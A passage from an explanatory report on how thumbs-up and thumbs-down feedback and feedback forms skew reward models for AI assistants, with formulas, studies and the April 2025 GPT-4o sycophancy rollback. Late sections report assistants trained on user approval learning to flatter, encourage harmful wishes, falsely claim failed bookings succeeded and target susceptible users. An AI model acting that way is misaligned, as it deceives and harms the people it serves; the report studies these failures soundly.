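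Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the judges are at fault. In their comparisons, a language model judge preferred the revisions the large model wrote without a complaint to those it wrote with one, even though the preferred revisions fixed fewer errors. They then looked only at cases where the revision written with a complaint fixed a planted error and the other didn't, so the right choice was clear. The judge chose correctly in 81% of these cases for the small model but only 55% for the large one. In real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%, respectively.

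Their explanation is that a judge tends to miss the same errors as the model it is judging. If a capable model can't find a mistake without help, a judge of similar ability probably won't notice when a complaint gets the mistake fixed, and will choose the answer with the nicer formatting. When the large model judged the small model's revisions in a further test, it was right 88% of the time about errors it could fix without a complaint, and 72% of the time about errors it could fix only with one.

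This is a serious objection to Liu and colleagues' reward-model comparisons, and it also affects their benchmarks, which GPT-4 scored. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a judge that always undervalued feedback should have lowered the scores on both benchmarks, and they rose on MT-Bench. The bias may be worse on WildBench because more errors go unnoticed on harder questions, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test whether their findings hold in training, though they expect them to.

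The two teams also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model whether each complaint would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, and kept only the 48% that passed. One complaint that failed came from a user who had asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without this filter, so their models may have learned some individual users' preferences.

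### Evidence from training

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' next messages without first turning them into ratings or rewritten answers. Let $x$ be the conversation, $y_i$ the $i$-th word or word fragment of the answer, $y_{<i}$ everything in the answer before it, and $o$ what the user wrote next. The method calculates

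$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y_i$. The top line shows the model the user's next message in advance, and the bottom line doesn't. If knowing the message makes a word less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training discourages that word. When a user asked for an email in a more formal tone, the method penalised words such as "Hey" and "Quick" and left most of the email alone. When the next message was an unrelated sum, $A_i$ was close to zero throughout. A thumbs-up applies to the whole email and can't show which words earned it.

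The team trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained signs of feedback. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmark measures, including two that don't use a model to judge the answers. Its score for following checkable instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its knowledge test score rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. When the team used randomly chosen conversations instead, the instruction score rose to 84.5%, the knowledge score stayed about the same, and results on difficult maths and coding prompts fell slightly. A smaller model made larger gains on one test but also got worse at maths and coding.

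These results indicate that user feedback can be useful despite its noise, though gains of about a point are small. They also suggest that the method matters. Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate complete new answers, while Kleine Buening and colleagues changed the probabilities of particular words. Selecting conversations that contained feedback also helped, but developers can do this only if users put their reactions into words.

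*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to a feedback form. Paid annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the team trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. Human judges' comparisons gave the resulting model 1634 on a chess-style rating scale, against 1465 for a model trained only on which of two answers the annotators preferred. That gap means winning about 73% of comparisons between the two, although the confidence interval is wide. Limiting both methods to the same number of training pairs hardly changed the result. The detailed annotation took only 9% longer, because annotators had to read both answers carefully in either case.

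The experiment didn't include rewrites made without the annotators' reasons, so some of the improvement may come from having a model revise its work. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) added machine-written explanations to the original comparisons. Models trained on this data learned more from the same amount of it and were less likely to ramble or make things up. That supports the idea that reasons discourage shortcuts such as rewarding length, but a machine's explanation may not match the person's reason for the choice.

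CH-Wang and colleagues invited annotators to explain praise as well as criticism, offering 20 categories of praise and 19 of criticism. Annotators still marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones. Giving people equal opportunity to explain praise and criticism therefore doesn't guarantee that they will explain both equally often, at least when their job is to examine answers closely. The rewriting model received the praise but changed only the disliked passages, so the benefit of explained praise remains unmeasured.

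### Cleaning complaints but not praise

A form that appears only after a thumbs-down lets a developer improve only the negative feedback. Staff or a language model can sort the complaints by reason, check whether an answer marked "inaccurate" really was, and discard complaints that are mistaken or purely personal. The filter that removed the request for vegan pasta relied on the user's explanation of what was wrong, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions. If another user gave a pasta recipe a thumbs-up because it happened to be vegan, the filter would have no explanation to evaluate.

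Judging by crowdworkers' verdicts on the BlenderBot 3 data, about 27,200 thumbs-downs went to good messages and 5,300 thumbs-ups went to bad ones. If a developer could find and remove every mistaken thumbs-down, 84% of the wrong labels would be gone. That would be a great improvement, but the remaining wrong labels would all be praise for bad messages, so they would push the reward model only towards whatever makes a bad answer appealing.

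The cleaning would also remove some justified complaints. For example, a developer who ignored every BlenderBot thumbs-down marked "other" would lose the 29% that went to bad messages. Suppose 100 people rate the claim that rice keeps for ten days, and 90 of them like it. If the developer discards half of the ten complaints because they lack a clear reason, the positivity rate rises from 90% to about 95% and the log-odds rise by about 0.69, just as they would if half of the dissatisfied users had never clicked.

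Developers can check praise too, but only with a judgement from elsewhere, such as a paid annotator's or a safety classifier's. Liu and colleagues found good reason to check it. In both of their collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the examples they read included users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. On LMSYS, where many people came to test models, some used praise to encourage the model to keep producing harmful material. On WildChat, praise tended to follow somewhat better-written requests than average, but a thumbs-up from either site would enter the training data as the same 1.

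## When skewed clicks change the ranking of answers

Training makes an assistant more likely to give answers that score higher than the alternatives. A feedback form that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change which answers those are, but one that raises some scores more than others can train the assistant to give answers that satisfy fewer people.

Suppose many users write that their cooked rice has been in the fridge for a week and ask what to make with it. Some get a flattering answer that praises their thrift and suggests fried rice, while others get a corrective answer that says the rice is too old to eat. If the flattering answer satisfies 60% of its readers and the corrective one 70%, a reward model that reflected satisfaction would score the corrective answer higher.

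### From satisfaction to score

As before, $q$ is the share of readers who like an answer, $a$ is the chance that one of them clicks thumbs-up, and $b$ is the chance that one of the others clicks thumbs-down. Out of $N$ readers, $Nqa$ click thumbs-up and $N(1-q)b$ click thumbs-down. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of a thumbs-up among clicks:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

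Taking logarithms gives the earlier rule that selective rating adds $\ln(a/b)$ to the log-odds of satisfaction. A reward model trained to tell thumbs-ups from thumbs-downs will give scores close to this sum if it has enough data.

Suppose $a$ is 2% and $b$ is 4% for both answers, and each has 10,000 readers. The flattering answer gets 120 thumbs-ups and 160 thumbs-downs, and the corrective one gets 140 thumbs-ups and 120 thumbs-downs. Their positivity rates, 43% and 54%, are both too low but in the right order.

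The company then adds a form after the thumbs-down. If the form halves $b$ for both answers, the rates rise to 60% and 70%, which match the true shares because satisfied and dissatisfied readers are now equally likely to click. If the form deters three-quarters of the complaints about both answers, the rates rise to 75% and 82%, which are too high but keep the answers in the correct order. The gap in log-odds is 0.44 in both cases because $\ln(a/b)$ adds the same amount to each answer's log-odds.

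But the form may not deter both groups equally. Someone who finds the praise a little hollow may not bother to fill it in, while someone told to throw out their dinner may be annoyed enough to do so. In the estimates for eBay, mild dissatisfaction also went mostly unreported. If $b$ falls to 1% for the flattering answer and stays at 4% for the corrective one, the positivity rates are 75% and 54%, so the answer that satisfies fewer people now scores higher.

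### How uneven the clicking has to be

With $F$ for flattering and $C$ for corrective, the order reverses when

$$\frac{a_F/b_F}{a_C/b_C} > \frac{q_C/(1-q_C)}{q_F/(1-q_F)}$$

The right side, which is 1.56 here, measures how much better the corrective answer is. The left side measures how much the clicking favours the flattering answer, and it is 1 when the form affects both answers equally and 4 in the reversed case.

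A form that deterred complaints about only the flattering answer would have to deter more than 36% of them to reverse the order. In the survey experiments, follow-up questions reduced the number of yeses by 7% to 18%. If a form reduced complaints about only the flattering answer by that much, that answer could rank above one that satisfied up to about 65% of readers, but not one that satisfied 70%. Realistic forms are therefore more likely to reverse the order when the two answers satisfy similar shares of readers, though a long compulsory form might deter more people than a survey question does.

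Differences in $a$ matter just as much. Without a form, the flattering answer would rank first if its satisfied readers clicked thumbs-up 3.2% of the time instead of 2%. Han and colleagues observed that heart reactions on Meta's assistant cluster in recommendations, personal writing and what they call AI bonding. People may like those answers more or just be readier to react to them, and we can't tell which from the clicks alone. A form could also bring the ranking closer to what readers think, if angry readers of corrections were already the most likely to complain and the form mainly deterred them.

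None of the studies discussed so far measured $a$ and $b$ separately for flattering and corrective answers. The formula gives the condition under which the order reverses, but not how often that happens.

### The same problem in medicine and political science

Researchers who study rare diseases often skew their data on purpose. They recruit most of the patients they can find but only a small fraction of healthy people, then compare the two groups' habits. Statisticians call this *outcome-dependent sampling*, because a person's chance of being in the data depends on whether they have the disease.

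The usual tool for such data is logistic regression, which predicts log-odds by adding up a constant and a weight for each factor, such as smoking. In 1979 the statisticians Ross Prentice and Ronald Pyke showed that it still estimates the weights correctly from these skewed samples and gets only the constant wrong. The estimate of smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' is therefore right, but the estimates of absolute risk are too high for everyone.

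Political scientists have the same difficulty with wars, which are far rarer than years of peace. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, consider events that are dozens to thousands of times rarer than their absence. A researcher can collect every war and a sample of the peaceful years, then correct the constant by subtracting

$$\ln\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right)$$

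where $\tau$ is the true share of events and $\bar y$ is their share in the sample.

For Meta's heart model, Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with hearts from about 0.1% to 10%, which makes the offset about 4.7. A message with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a heart would get a score that implies a one-in-ten chance. If the team chose the extra hearted messages without regard to their content, every message's score rose by the same 4.7 and the ranking didn't change.

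This works only if recruitment depends on the outcome alone. If a hospital is more likely to recruit smokers with the disease than non-smokers with the disease, smoking will look more dangerous than it is. For an AI assistant, the outcome is the reader's opinion, and deciding to click corresponds to being recruited. If a feedback form deters complaints equally for every kind of answer, only the constant changes, but if it mostly deters complaints about flattery, it changes the weight the reward model gives to flattery, just as the hospital's recruitment changed the weight on smoking.

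The correction also requires the true share of events. Zelig, a statistics package that implements the method, lets users enter a range, such as 5% to 10%, if they don't know the exact share. Meta can count its hearts, but a developer with only thumbs data doesn't know what share of all readers were satisfied. The developer doesn't need that share to rank answers if $a/b$ is the same for all of them. If $a/b$ differs between answers, correcting the constant won't fix the ranking.

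### From scores to what the assistant writes

Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. The model that best balances reward against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}$$

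Suppose the original model gives flattering and corrective answers equally often, and the developer uses the log-odds of a thumbs-up as the reward. In the reversed example, the flattering answer scores 1.10 and the corrective one 0.15. At a penalty strength of 1, the gap of 0.94 multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.6, so the trained model gives the flattering answer 72% of the time. At a strength of 0.5, it does so 87% of the time.

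The table compares these results with training on readers' true satisfaction. The last column assumes that the form continues to deter complaints about flattery.

| Reward and penalty strength | Flattering answers | Readers satisfied | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 65% | 62% |
| Skewed clicks, 1 | 72% | 63% | 67% |
| Skewed clicks, 0.5 | 87% | 61% | 71% |
| True satisfaction, 1 | 39% | 66% | 60% |
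| True satisfaction, 0.5 | 29% | 67% | 58% |

Training on skewed clicks makes the assistant worse but raises its ratings, and training on true satisfaction does the opposite. An A/B test that compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would pick the wrong model in both cases, even though both groups saw the same form. These figures describe the theoretical optimum, which real training only approaches.

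The effect also depends on how the developer turns scores into rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that using log-odds as the reward exaggerates differences between answers that are already good. With log-odds and a penalty strength of 1, improving an answer from 99% to 99.9% approval makes the model ten times as likely to choose it, relative to the alternatives. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the approval probability, the same improvement makes it only 1.01 times as likely.

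In the reversed example, using the logarithm of the probability as the reward would produce 58% flattering answers instead of 72%. That reduces the damage, but the flattering answer still ranks above the corrective one. This reward is also more sensitive to a uniform skew. If a form deters three-quarters of complaints about both answers, log-odds rewards still lead to 61% corrective answers, the same as without the form. With the logarithm of the probability, the share of corrective answers falls from 56% to 52%, because both approval rates are now high and the difference between them has less effect on the reward.

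*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a reward model can pick the best of several answers even if it distorts their scores, as long as it keeps them in the right order. That is enough for a developer who generates four answers and keeps the best one, but using the scores directly in reinforcement learning also requires the gaps between them to be about right.

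### Readers who click thumbs-up to avoid the form

So far, everyone who clicks has given their real opinion. Now let $c$ be the chance that a dissatisfied reader clicks thumbs-up to avoid the form. The odds of a thumbs-up become

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{a}{b} + \frac{c}{b}$$

False thumbs-ups add to the odds, whereas silence multiplies them. Suppose a quarter of the people who would have complained about either answer click thumbs-up instead, so that $b$ falls from 4% to 3% and $c$ is 1%. The positivity rates rise to 57% and 65%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap in log-odds shrinks from 0.44 to 0.35, so the reward model learns a smaller difference between the two answers.

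If only readers of the flattering answer do this, the rates are 57% and 54%, and the order reverses. The order reverses when about 19% of the readers who would have complained about the flattering answer click thumbs-up instead, compared with 36% if they stay silent, because each false thumbs-up both removes a complaint and adds praise. However, the survey evidence gives more reason to expect silence than false thumbs-ups.

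### Choosing what to predict

Instead of comparing thumbs-ups with thumbs-downs, a developer can predict whether an answer will get a thumbs-up, counting everything else as a 0, or predict whether it will get a thumbs-down and reward a low probability. Each cell in the table gives the value for the flattering answer first and the corrective one second, with 10,000 readers for each.

| What the form does | Positivity rate | Thumbs-ups | Thumbs-downs |
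|---|---|---|---|
| No form | 43% / 54% | 120 / 140 | 160 / 120 |
| Halves complaints about both | 60% / 70% | 120 / 140 | 80 / 60 |
| Deters three-quarters of complaints about flattery | 75% / 54% | 120 / 140 | 40 / 120 |
| Turns a quarter of complaints about both into thumbs-ups | 57% / 65% | 160 / 170 | 120 / 90 |
| Turns a quarter of complaints about flattery into thumbs-ups | 57% / 54% | 160 / 140 | 120 / 120 |

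If dissatisfied readers stay silent because of the form, predicting thumbs-ups always ranks the answers correctly, because the number of thumbs-ups doesn't depend on $b$. Predicting thumbs-downs is the riskiest choice. A form that deters just over 25% of complaints about the flattering answer, and none about the corrective one, reverses that ranking. False thumbs-ups distort all three measures.

The weakness of predicting thumbs-ups is that it depends heavily on $a$. The flattering answer would overtake the corrective one if its satisfied readers were just 17% more likely to click. They would have to be 56% more likely when thumbs-ups are compared with thumbs-downs.

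Predicting clicks on a single button also confuses quality with how often people click. On BlenderBot 3, users clicked both buttons less often in conversations where the safety filter flagged many messages. At the rates given earlier, a model predicting thumbs-ups would score these conversations about 0.56 lower in log-odds than ordinary ones, while a model predicting thumbs-downs would score them about 0.41 better. Comparing the two buttons reduces the difference to 0.14, because most of the drop in clicking cancels out.

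Nie and colleagues trained one model on thumbs-up clicks and another on thumbs-down clicks, each time counting every reply without that click as a 0. They dropped the thumbs-down model because its results were less consistent. Dropping it also avoids using the clicks that a form shown after a thumbs-down would distort most, though they don't give this as a reason.

#### Treating silence as disapproval

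If every answer without a thumbs-up is scored 0, a reader who liked an answer but didn't click counts against it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a positive signal, such as copying an answer, as the product of two unobserved factors: whether the user liked the answer and whether they were inclined to act. The signal appears only when both are true. The team suggests that people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. A model trained on copying could therefore rate good casual replies as bad.

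Researchers measured the harm by simulating users who acted on only some of the answers they liked, using three public datasets in which every answer already had a rating. A reward model that treated every answer users didn't act on as bad explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings. A model that also estimated how likely users were to act explained 31%, 52% and 79%. On one dataset, the two models differed by about 65 percentage points when users acted on a tenth of the answers they liked, but by about 10 points when they acted on nine-tenths.

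Real clicks are far rarer than one in ten, so the simulation may understate the problem. But the measure also counts errors that don't affect rankings. If 2% of satisfied readers click, whatever the kind of answer, a model that predicts clicks will greatly underestimate satisfaction but still rank the answers correctly.

The team's training experiment is more informative because it tested the resulting assistants. One model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a safety test, when trained with the simpler reward and 0.93 when trained with the adjusted reward. This suggests that treating silence as disapproval can change an assistant's behaviour as well as the scale of the reward scores. But the simulation treated every positive signal as sincere, so it can't show what happens when users click thumbs-up to avoid a form.

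### Skews that belong to the question

Sometimes $a/b$ depends on what the user asked but not on how the assistant answered. For example, programmers may complain readily about any faulty code, while people chatting about their day rarely complain. In such cases, $\ln(a/b)$ is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when a developer compares those answers.

Adding a constant to the reward for every answer to one prompt also has no effect in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. The constant multiplies all the answers' probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Han and colleagues' method of keeping the best of four answers to each prompt is likewise unaffected.

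Skewed clicks can change the ranking when developers compare answers to different questions. Lambert describes two ways to choose examples for further training. Developers can keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. Suppose satisfied users click thumbs-up 2% of the time everywhere, while dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 4% of the time on coding answers and 1% of the time in casual chat. Thumbs-up would then make up 54% of the clicks on a coding answer that satisfies 70% of users, and 67% of the clicks on a chat reply that satisfies only half. A developer who scored answers by this percentage and kept the highest scores overall would choose the chat reply over the coding answer.

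Nie and colleagues' rejection sampling uses both kinds of comparison. It picks the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, then keeps that reply only if its score clears a threshold shared by all prompts. A skew that shifts every reply to a prompt equally can't change which one scores highest, but it can change whether that reply is kept. If predicted thumbs-ups count towards the score, topics where people click generously will supply more than their share of the training examples. The model might then get better at chat and worse at code, even though each chosen reply was the best available.

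The team met a similar problem when it used average scores to find difficult prompts. It solved this by instead measuring how much the scores varied among several replies to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change their spread. The fix helps only with choosing prompts and doesn't make a score for chat comparable with a score for code.

A skew that depends on the answer is harder to avoid. In the rice example, both answers respond to the same question, so comparing them directly doesn't help.

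### Methods that train directly on thumbs

Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an alternative that needs only single answers labelled good or bad, for example by a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired the method.

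KTO measures how much more likely training has made an answer, $r = \ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, and compares this with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted. The value of an answer is

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if users liked it}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if they disliked it}\end{cases}$$

Training increases this value by making liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. The function $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, and the constant $\beta$ controls how soon it flattens. As a result, answers that are already very likely or very unlikely under the model have little further influence.

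To handle imbalance, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ so that liked answers have 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of disliked ones. If there are ten times as many thumbs-downs as thumbs-ups, each thumbs-up should count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that disliked answers may need more total weight in tasks where avoiding bad answers matters more, such as preventing toxic replies.

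To test this, they discarded up to 90% of the liked answers and increased the weight on the rest. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. That is good evidence that KTO can work despite a shortage of one kind of rating. But the team discarded answers at random, so every kind of liked answer lost about the same share, and the experiment tested only uniform skew, which is harmless.

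Weighting can't undo an uneven skew, because it multiplies every thumbs-up by the same number. In the reversed example, the two answers together have 260 thumbs-ups and 160 thumbs-downs. Weighting the thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs to equal totals lowers the answers' positivity rates from 75% and 54% to 65% and 42%, and the flattering answer is still ahead.

Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the guide to a widely available version of the method, lists a default of 1 for both weights and advises developers to increase the weight of the rarer label. If a developer keeps the defaults, the balance depends on the interface, so a form that deters complaints also reduces their total influence on training. The guide adds that some people have trained successfully on only liked or only disliked answers. A product with just a thumbs-down button, like OpenAI's Playground, could therefore supply usable data,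 but the data would not show what users liked.

KTO also handles disagreement differently from DPO. When people disagree about which of two answers is better, DPO can favour the minority's choice if the majority is narrow and the original model was already much more likely to give that answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, the best possible KTO model always gives the majority's choice. This is useful if the disagreement is random noise. But the proof concerns the majority in the data. If a form keeps so many people from giving feedback that a minority of readers becomes a majority of raters, KTO will favour that minority's choice.

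Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why single ratings can replace comparisons. They prove that the loss for classifying answers as good or bad is always larger than the DPO loss on the same answers, so reducing the classification loss also lowers the upper limit on the DPO loss. In their experiments, training on the classification loss alone did worse than DPO, but it improved markedly when they subtracted the midpoint between the average scores of liked and disliked answers. A constant offset in the scores can therefore make training less effective even when it doesn't change the ranking.

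Their proof assumes that the liked and disliked answers come from the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues doubt this holds in practice, because a model that writes well but codes badly will collect thumbs-ups mostly for writing and thumbs-downs mostly for code. They therefore reweight the thumbs-downs to match the prompts that got thumbs-ups. This reweighting assumes that the two sets differ only in their prompts. It would give two answers to the same question about week-old rice the same weight, even if the form had deterred many complaints about the flattering one.

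## What happened when models were tuned on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and started withdrawing the update three days after it reached everyone. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

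### The April update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made this worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

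An invented example shows how an extra reward can change which answer training favours. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer 1 point and a corrective one 2, while the thumbs reward gives the flattering answer 3 and the corrective one 1. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer totals 1.6 and the corrective one 2.2, so training favours the correction. At a weight of 0.6, the totals are 2.8 and 2.6, so training favours the flattery.

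Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed without the real weights or a public test of the same update with that reward removed. The explanations also differ in emphasis. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later it named several changes that may have contributed, and called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who investigated found a single cause: they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

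Before the release, OpenAI tried a handful of candidate versions on some of its users. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and validated people too much. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good. It released HH because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

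The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because thumbs ratings were among the test's measures. Return visits and side-by-side preferences are separate measures, but flattery can improve those too.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. That version, from late March, was one of the "last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic, so the thumbs reward added in April can't be the only cause. Thumbs data may still have contributed to the earlier sycophancy, because OpenAI said in its first account that it regularly uses such data to teach its models.

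The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

OpenAI does not blame the design of the buttons in either account. Revising how it collects feedback could include changing the buttons, but OpenAI gives no details. It says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but does not say what a thumbs-up usually means.

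### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI kept using feedback from users. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

That December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). He thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on these signals and could now benefit from the extra engagement. Someone who had worked on GPT-4o described the model's effect on daily use as a "'wow' bump".

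Schechner and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4o's appeal to comparisons in which ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day. They attribute less of it to thumbs ratings. Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement in science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals for later updates because people liked the model, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe.

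User feedback can also be used to test models. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that a new default model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). This kind of test depends on users saying why they flagged a conversation. The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use, because users flagged these conversations after an answer had gone wrong, and even the same model might avoid some of those errors on a second attempt.

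### Which conversations Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues studied user ratings of another assistant, Claude, but did not train a model on them. They sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 and used a language model to grade each one for three risks. The conversation might distort the user's beliefs, for example if Claude agrees that a supposed government plot is real. It might replace the user's values, as when Claude calls the user's partner "toxic" and the user accepts that judgment. Or it might take over a personal decision, as when Claude writes a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

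Users rated interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these positively more often than they did rated interactions overall. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't come simply from people rating conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

The team then looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Ratings were again above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't really their own.

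These last results are partly a product of the method. The signs of a false belief included users saying things like "you've opened my eyes", which is praise. The signs of a mistaken action included "I regretted it instantly", and someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The contrast still matters for training, because people can't complain about a false belief until they discover it is false. For example, if Claude convinces someone that week-old rice is safe, and they rate the answer before eating any, their rating will reflect their relief at being told so.

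The higher ratings for risky conversations don't prove that users preferred the risky answers. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a different part of it. People also chose whether to rate, and those who treat Claude as a mentor may give a thumbs-up to almost anything it writes. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, because they never saw one.

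The grading adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe, but an error of one level can move a conversation from mild to moderate, and so into the group with raised ratings.

#### A preference model that was nearly neutral

Sharma and colleagues tested whether training would reward such answers. They used a preference model (also called a reward model) that had been through Anthropic's standard training to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant into one of the three risks, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from increasingly large groups.

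The share of risky answers changed little as the preference model had more answers to choose from, which suggests that it neither favored nor penalized them much. The raw thumbs data would have suggested a stronger preference for risky answers, so a company's reward can be more neutral than its users' clicks. But a neutral reward also does little to reduce risky answers from an assistant that already gives them.

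The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy. Two answers with identical advice sometimes received different grades because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The experiment also tested a finished preference model, so it can't show what would happen if Anthropic gave thumbs data more weight.

### Training on simulated approval

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models simulated the users. In each round, these simulated users talked to an assistant and rated it, and the researchers trained it on the ratings with KTO. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The study used about 128,000 opening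 situations across four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | Taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
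| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Ordinary training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can therefore overcome a model's earlier safety training. The result doesn't show how often real users would reward the same behaviour, because the researchers designed the users in the experiment to reward it.

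A second experiment made a weaker assumption, that only 2% of users in the conversations about personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. The assistant learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. This behaviour would be hard to detect from an average positivity rate, because 98% of users were getting good answers.

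The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples had little effect on the conversations about personal problems, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. It stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from travelling, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

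The same problems appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues simulated all the raters because repeatedly releasing such models to real people would, they explain, be expensive and perhaps unethical. Nobody seems to have replicated the study since.

None of the simulated users had to fill in a form after a low rating. Training on approval can therefore produce flattery and deception even when both ratings take the same effort.

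### How a changed model changes its own ratings

Williams and colleagues kept the same kinds of users throughout training. Real users can leave, arrive or change their habits when an assistant changes, and the next model then learns from a different set of ratings.

Suppose half of an assistant's users enjoy praise and half prefer to hear when they are wrong. A flattering answer satisfies 90% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 65% overall. A corrective answer satisfies 60% and 80%, or 70% overall. If the company releases a more flattering model anyway and half of the second group stop using it, the flattering answer satisfies 73% of the remaining users and the corrective one 67%. The order reverses once more than a quarter of the second group have left. Nobody's taste has changed and everyone still rates answers honestly, but a model trained on the new ratings will flatter more,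 which may drive away more of the second group.

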